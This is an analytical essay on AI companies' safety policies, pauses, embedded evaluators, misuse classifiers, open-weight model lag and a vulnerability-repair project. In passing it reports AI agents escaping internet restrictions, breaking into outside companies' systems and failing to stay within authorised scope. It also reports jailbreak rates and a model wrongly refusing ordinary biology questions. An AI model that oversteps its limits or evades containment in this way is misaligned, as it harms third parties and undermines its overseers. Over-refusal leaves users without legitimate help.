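Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence that all of them are careful. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90% confident in each one's safety argument. If these judgements are independent, it can be only 66% confident in all four (0.9⁴), which is not strong evidence. The promise doesn't apply if even one of the four isn't careful. An assurance contract has a similar all-or-nothing condition, but its signers also bind one another, whereas Anthropic alone decides whether its condition is met.

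These are minimum duties. In version 3.1, Anthropic made it clearer that it may pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate.

Anthropic also has a procedure for arguing that its own models add little to a danger others have already created. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses this argument to proceed, its published Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. These requirements are stricter than an unconditional exception, but an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for one.

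### Google DeepMind, Meta and the baseline

Google DeepMind's clause was broader than OpenAI's and had no conditions like OpenAI's four. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good" and presented its safeguards as recommendations to the industry. It argued that some of them would do much less good unless everyone adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

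Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered only catastrophic outcomes that were "net new", meaning that people couldn't already achieve them with existing tools and resources. Meta promised to stop development at the highest risk level, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" such an outcome. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own did not reach the highest risk level.

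Defining danger relative to models already available can weaken a safety policy even if nobody invokes an exception, because small increases add up, as they do in a chain of EU reference models. Suppose each generation of models adds five percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and a company treats an increase of ten points as dangerous. If the company compares each model with the best one already available, no model ever reaches the threshold, whereas the second generation would reach it if the comparison were with a novice who has no AI.

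OpenAI also uses "net new" as one of its criteria for which capabilities to track. But its Frontier Governance Framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons similarly gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Fixing the year stops rivals' later releases from making a new model look harmless by comparison, so a fixed baseline may matter as much as the wording of a competitor clause.

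### How much one more unsafeguarded model adds

The case for counting only added risk starts from the weakest-link problem. If every would-be attacker already uses a rival's unfiltered model, a second developer's filters prevent no attacks, but they may still drive away customers and reduce the revenue that funds its safety research. This is a strong argument, since the value of a safeguard depends on the harm it prevents.

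In practice, though, some attackers won't know about the rival's model or be able to get it, and others will already have an account with the second company. Suppose each unsafeguarded model reaches 60% of would-be attackers, independently of the others:

| Unsafeguarded models | Attackers who can reach at least one | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0 points |
| 2 | 84.0% | 24.0 points |
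| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 99.0% | 1.5 points |

Suppose five developers all follow a rule that lets them drop their safeguards if doing so adds less than ten percentage points to attackers' access. If two of them break the rule, the third may drop its safeguards, because that adds only 9.6 points. The fourth and fifth may then follow. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would reduce access by only 1.5 points. But if all five restored fully effective safeguards, access would fall from 99% to zero.

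Counted this way, the five developers' individual contributions add up to less than eight points, which leaves more than 91 points of the danger assigned to nobody. Dividing the total equally would give each developer about 20 points, a much stronger reason to act. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. Together they take every villager's lunch, although no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager.

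Added risk is still the right measure for a developer that is certain it can't influence other developers. Leading AI companies can rarely be certain of this, because rivals watch what they do and some have clauses in their safety policies that let them respond. If a company drops its filters because one rival is careless, another company may use that decision to justify dropping its own.

The argument is also weak if the rival's model might not stay dangerous. The rival could add filters to a closed model next month, and a company that had removed its own would then be prolonging the danger. Releasing an open-weight model is harder to undo. It would be reasonable to let a developer justify removing safeguards only by pointing to dangers that nobody can reverse, and to require it to restore them if that changes.

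A rival's carelessness gives a developer almost no excuse to weaken its own safeguards against accidents, because the risks from separate models add up. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not make Anthropic's break-ins at three other companies less harmful.

### What a company owes when others don't do their part

There is also a moral question about how much a careful company must give up because its rivals won't do their share. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the case of duties to help people in need.

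Suppose five developers should pay 10 in total for a set of safety tests, or 2 each, and two of them refuse. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that a duty to help others should not demand a greater sacrifice from someone than it would if everybody did their part. On his view, the other three must still pay 2 each but need not pay the 3.33 each that would cover the whole cost. David Miller defends a similar limit in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He thinks justice requires people only to do their fair share, though they may have other good reasons to do more.

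Critics usually answer with a rescue case. Two adults pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one adult walks away. The other could easily save both children, but has done a fair share after saving one. The rescuer also has a fair complaint against the adult who left, but few people would accept either fact as a reason to let the second child drown. Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), and Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), are among those who think one can have a duty to take up the slack left by others.

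Murphy's limit gives some support to a company that refuses to pause alone. Suppose each company would lose 2 units from a three-month pause if they all paused, but a company that paused alone would lose customers and be down 6 units. Under Murphy's limit, the company would not have to accept the loss of 6, but it might still have to accept a loss of 2, which could allow it to pause alone for about one month. So even on this more lenient view, a rival's refusal reduces what the company has to do but does not excuse it from doing anything.

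A developer often can't make up for safety work that its rivals don't do. It can pay for the whole set of tests, but it can't filter requests to a rival's model. If the rival doesn't filter them, the developer can at most offer its own filters, help potential victims defend themselves, or campaign for a law.

A more serious difficulty for the companies is that Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, whereas much of a developer's safety work prevents its own product from causing harm. A factory can't justify poisoning a river by saying it has already done its fair share to keep the water clean. It would have to show that the river is already so polluted that its own waste makes no difference. Similarly, a developer that wants to drop its safeguards has to rely on the added-risk argument rather than fairness.

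### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks the company should never have seemed to promise a unilateral pause. In his view, a safety policy works best when it sets ambitious goals that staff can reach. The old policy did this when it pushed many teams to make Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. But it failed at higher levels, where the required security might have meant pausing for years. Staff would then have had a strong reason to conclude that a model was just below the danger threshold.

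Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone. He expects it would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thinks such a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance. He describes the promises in the appendix mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

His weakest argument is that the industry isn't in a prisoner's dilemma because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so the argument works only if those companies would also refuse a pause that bound everybody. They might, but then it is hard to see why Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, which usually means that everybody would prefer the joint solution.

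Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old promise already had an exception. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, since 11 others adopted similar policies after Anthropic's first one. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on other companies, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

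Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that admitting the change was better than hiding it, but he thinks Anthropic broke a promise. Its employees had told critics that the policy bound the company, and some people supported or joined Anthropic partly for that reason. He objects to Anthropic still calling its plans "commitments", because it has shown it will change them when they become too burdensome.

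His strongest objection is that version 3 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a danger threshold. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was crossing one without equivalent protection, so the risk Anthropic added would be small. Under version 3, Anthropic could create a danger that doesn't exist yet and justify it on the grounds that a rival will probably be careless later. Other companies could then cite Anthropic's conduct under the clauses in their own policies. The duty to publish a Risk Report makes this harder to do quietly, but doesn't prevent it.

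Mowshowitz also predicted that Anthropic would not carry out a long pause that seriously hurt the company, and said he would publicly admit he was wrong if it did.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some work without waiting for rivals. In the summer, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It later delayed training its next model, though even that may not be the long and costly pause Mowshowitz had in mind.

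OpenAI followed its summer pause with a wider one in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for each stage of a model's life: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

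These pauses show that a company can stop alone despite competition, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that a company would do so mainly to protect other people. Both companies' agents had just broken into outside systems, which exposed the companies to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. Both also had a technical problem to fix. A company whose model was behaving well but could help strangers build a weapon would have less to gain from a pause.

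Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them continue it.

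### The promise of embedded evaluators

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic without waiting for other companies. These *embedded* evaluators would have employee-like access, so they could follow a model's training and question staff instead of only testing the finished product. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise worked like a competitor clause that raises standards, because one company's better practice led a rival to commit to it too.

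Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they could have little effect if evaluators got too little access or money, or if companies ignored their findings when making important decisions. Apollo proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. This would make it harder for a company to give evaluators a lot of access but nothing definite to judge.

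Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's policy bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. That rule may not apply to Accenture, which has a different role, but the same concern about conflicts of interest does.

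The arrangement with METR is more convincing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was also one of the evaluators.

OpenAI took longer, and a dispute over contact with evaluators came first. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The dispute is hard to judge from outside, but embedded evaluators depend on staff who feel free to talk to them.

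On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are much less demanding, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

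## Misuse safeguards when open-weight models follow within months

An evaluator working inside OpenAI or Anthropic can check how well the company's filters stop misuse of its own models, but can't see what blocked misusers do next. Some will give up, and others will move to a model without the safeguard, which is called displacement. An open-weight model is an obvious destination, because anyone can download its parameters and run it outside its developer's control. Most published estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. A filter on a closed model may therefore prevent much less misuse once those months have passed.

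### What the filters do and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers as a second layer. Anthropic's are called Constitutional Classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

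That version checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less compute. A simple probe reads signals the model already produces while it writes, so screening every conversation adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. If the larger classifier uses a fifth as much compute as the model, running it on all traffic would add 20% to the compute needed, while running it on 5.5% adds 1.1%.

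| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Wrongly refused, per million | 3,800 | 500 |

The saving in computing is large, but the improvement in the refusal rate is harder to judge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured the increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic said at the time was not statistically significant. The newer figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so much of the apparent improvement probably has another cause, such as a different sample or setting.

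The newer version also seems harder to break. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in 198,000 attempts against the new one. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts. If the new design were no better and weaknesses turned up at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

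Filters hinder users much more when a model is unusually dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company's estimate that its safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct triggers, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05%. When a filter triggers, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing because of these safeguards.

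According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut diversions of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes cyber filters with a deliberately wide safety margin. These filters wrongly blocked requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but triggered more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

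Mowshowitz defends the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without the filters, customers would have had the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The filters therefore let the company sell a model it would otherwise have held back, which gives it a private reason to pay for them.

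According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology filter also works in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more computing power examines those that are. For cyber requests, OpenAI combines filters with trained refusals and limits on risky accounts. Its new monitoring reportedly adds 20% to computing costs, but that figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 1% because the monitoring is largely meant to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself.

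Anthropic has published the design of its misuse safeguard, so other developers can copy it. An open-weight developer can use the safeguard on its own paid service but can't impose it on people who download the weights.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

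*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

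The US government's testers got similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model comparable to a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project that uses a different general index, put the model's overall lag at 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure, an October 2026 estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

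| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's series shows the cyber gap narrowing, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, and the two organizations used different tests.

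The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the same level, so it doesn't show how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had reached 60. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

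The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. In a joint assessment with the British institute, CAISI (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so this shows a danger mainly to small and poorly protected organisations. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that the model solved tasks from a suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

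A developer's own comparison can overstate its model's abilities. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

### Displacement and coverage

Let *c* be the share of use that takes place on safeguarded models, and assume that misusers are spread across models in the same way as everyone else. Let *s* be the share of the misusers stopped by a safeguard who successfully move to a model without it. If the safeguards stop every attempt on the models they cover, then

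share of misuse blocked = *c* × (1 − *s*).

| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| *c* = 0.9 | 90% | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| *c* = 0.99 | 99% | 49.5% | 19.8% | 0% |

When safeguards cover 90% of the market (*c* = 0.9), they block 90% of misuse if none of the people they stop successfully switch to an uncovered model (*s* = 0), 45% if half do (*s* = 0.5), and none if all do (*s* = 1). When *s* is high, covering more of the market helps very little. At *s* = 0.8, raising *c* from 0.9 to 0.99 blocks less than two more percentage points of misuse. Making it harder to switch, so that *s* falls to 0.5, blocks another 27 points at the original coverage.

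Extending the safeguard to the last 1% of the market would raise the blocked share from 19.8% to 100%, because there would be no unprotected model to move to and *s* would be zero. The weakest-link model describes the extreme case, in which everyone moves and only full coverage works. Full coverage is no longer possible for any ability that a published open-weight model already has, since nobody can recall the copies.

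Nobody seems to have measured *s* for AI misuse. It would be difficult to measure, because no developer can observe a person who has switched to a private copy of a model.

### Why market share cannot settle what is enough

A rule that treats safeguards as sufficient once they cover, say, 90% of use could overestimate how much misuse they block, because misusers choose models differently from other customers. If safeguarded models have 90% of all use but only 60% of would-be misusers, their filters can't block more than 60% of misuse, even if no misuser switches to a model without safeguards.

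The ability of the best unsafeguarded model matters more than its popularity. A model with 1% of the market is enough for displacement if it can do what the misuser wants. Unfiltered models that can't perform the task make no difference, however many there are or how popular they are. A sensible coverage rule would start from a specific harm, estimate how capable a model must be to contribute to it, and check whether any unsafeguarded model has reached that level. The result could differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same month.

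The skill and equipment needed to run the model also affect *s*. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight of Nvidia's H200 AI chips. Few novices own a machine with that much memory, but they may be able to rent one or use a hosting company. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

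An open-weight model can be much cheaper to use than a closed one. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

The damage prevented also depends on who is left after most novices give up. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 800 are novices and 200 are skilled attackers. All the novices and half the skilled attackers use safeguarded models, so *c* is 0.9. After the filters stop them, 80 novices and 90 skilled attackers manage to move to unsafeguarded models. The filters have blocked 730 people, or 73%. But if each skilled attacker does 50 times as much damage as a novice, the filters have prevented only about 11% of the damage.

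The result changes if one counts only the damage that the model makes possible. A novice may gain much more from AI help than a trained specialist. If the model adds ten times as much to the damage a novice can do as it adds for a skilled attacker, the same filters prevent about 88% of the added damage. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds concerns this kind of help to novices. Filters that stop mostly novices are much more useful against that danger than against professional hackers.

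### What a few months are worth

The most hopeful view of partial safeguards is that they give defenders more time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Suppose hospitals need six months to install a defence after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability. Without filters on the closed model, they are exposed for all six months. If the filters hold and an unsafeguarded model with the same ability arrives after four months, the hospitals are exposed for two months, or not at all if it arrives after seven.

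The lag helps less when a defence takes longer to build. If a defence takes two years, a four-month lag reduces the exposure from 24 months to 20. The argument is therefore more convincing for software, which companies can often repair in weeks, than for biology, where defences may require new vaccines or laboratories.

Even software companies can waste the time before open-weight models catch up. In another study from late October 2026, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed developers' filters cannot prevent this, so a fix has to reach users quickly once its details are public.

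Filters might also lengthen the lag, because some open-weight developers may train partly on closed models' answers. A filter that withholds dangerous cyber answers from customers would also withhold them from a company collecting training material. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on cyber tasks. The explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3's results don't establish it, since Moonshot may have put less work into cyber ability.

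### The case that filters add cost and little else

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think the filters achieve too little. Determined attackers have the most reason to learn how to run another model, so the people who do the most harm may also be the most likely to switch. The filters also obstruct legitimate work by biologists and security staff. Some of them will switch to open-weight models too, and their money will help the developers of unsafeguarded models grow.

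OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies' commercial interest is also a reason to discount these warnings. It is less relevant to the filters, which make the companies' own products less convenient.

The objection that filters use too much computing has become much weaker. Suppose a filter in 2025 added 23.7% to computing, blocked 90% of misuse with no displacement, and was only just worth running. If a filter's value is proportional to the misuse it blocks, one that adds 1% is worth running even if it blocks only 3.8%. With coverage of 0.9, it blocks at least that much until about 96% of the people it stops successfully move elsewhere. This calculation leaves out wrongful refusals of customers, which were probably a bigger drawback than the added computing when Fable 5 launched.

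A developer considering dropping its filters, perhaps under a competitor clause, should therefore assess each kind of misuse separately. If a downloadable model already gives novices the same help with a particular cyberattack, a filter against that attack may do little. This would not justify removing the biology filter, or leaving a more capable successor unprotected against attacks that no open-weight model can yet carry out.

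### What open-weight developers can do, and why they might not

Open-weight models have benefits that a closed service can't easily match. Users can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Researchers can study the models' internals, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

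Publishing a model's weights takes away most of the developer's safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones, improve the protections on existing copies or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the published version, but people with the weights can often reverse it.

The refusals may be incomplete to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

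Because an open-weight developer can't correct a mistake after release, careful testing beforehand should be worth more to the public than it is for a closed model. Yet CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2's cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, and a Chinese government academy had tested an earlier GLM model. OpenAI did more for its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3. This is the right kind of test for a model whose safeguards may not last, because the result doesn't depend on those safeguards.

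The commercial incentives mostly favour wide use. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own service. TechInformed reports that the model's licence requires certain hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and some large products to display its brand. Both companies gain when their models are widely used, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A closed developer has a similar problem, but it runs the service and keeps the account records, so victims and regulators have an obvious place to start. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, so their developers can't earn official approval through it.

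An open-weight developer can also argue that holding back would change little. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks would have been GLM-5.2, which was only a month older. But the one-month gap understates the difference in capability, since GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps of the simulated network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The developer of the most capable open-weight model has more influence over displacement than any of its open-weight rivals, because its model determines how much help a misuser can get without passing a filter.

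Developers that plan to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through a filtered service, which gives outsiders time to test it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July. Eleven days is a short time for testing, and Moonshot was not obliged to wait for the results, but the order is sensible because publishing weights, unlike offering a service, is irreversible.

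Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models resisted later attempts to teach them that knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The method is harder to apply to knowledge useful for cyberattacks, because much of what is needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

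Hosting companies could provide some of the missing protection. Moonshot already negotiates with certain hosts, so it could require them to run misuse filters as a condition of the licence. This wouldn't affect skilled attackers with their own computers, but novices who depend on a hosting service would meet a filter there too, which would lower *s* for the group least able to run a model alone.

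## One developer's model used to repair everyone's software

Filters are meant to keep attackers from using a dangerous model. A developer can also use the model to fix the software flaws that attackers would look for, and a fixed flaw can't be exploited whichever model attackers use. Anthropic has tried this through Project Glasswing since 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

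### Members, money and terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could scan both their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

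Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for use of the model. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The credits are presumably valued at Anthropic's own prices, so they cost the company less than $100 million. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organizations: $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two security projects through the Linux Foundation.

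On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these members could affect more than 100 million people. In October, six months after the project began with a chosen group, Anthropic moved the members into its permanent Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer filters.

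### Found, reported and repaired

After one month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

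The record is fuller for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its models first identify a possible flaw, which Anthropic or an outside security firm may then check. The flaw is reported to the program's maintainers, and only they can release a repair. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the public count of reports and repairs as it stood in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

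| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

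In May, Anthropic said the number of repairs was low partly because it had reported the flaws only recently. It also thought it was missing some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. By November, the lack of time was a much weaker explanation. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of those flaws in over five months.

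Some of the reports may not need a repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. He also found only 202 repairs in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard listed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own published records, so others can repeat his count.

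The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was also troubled by the lack of repairs and by Anthropic's refusal to release details. Some secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unrepaired, but it makes the 10,000 flaws found by partners much weaker evidence of safer software than Mozilla's 271 repairs.

### Where the best-shot model fits

wolfSSL is a free encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in it, and the maintainers have since fixed it. Anybody who installs the new version is protected, including rival AI developers that paid nothing. A second developer that found the same flaw would have added nothing. This is very close to a best-shot good, for which one capable contributor can be enough.

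A repair also avoids the weakest-link problem with filters, because it protects against misuse of any developer's model, filtered or not. Rivals can free-ride on the search for flaws without making the search less effective.

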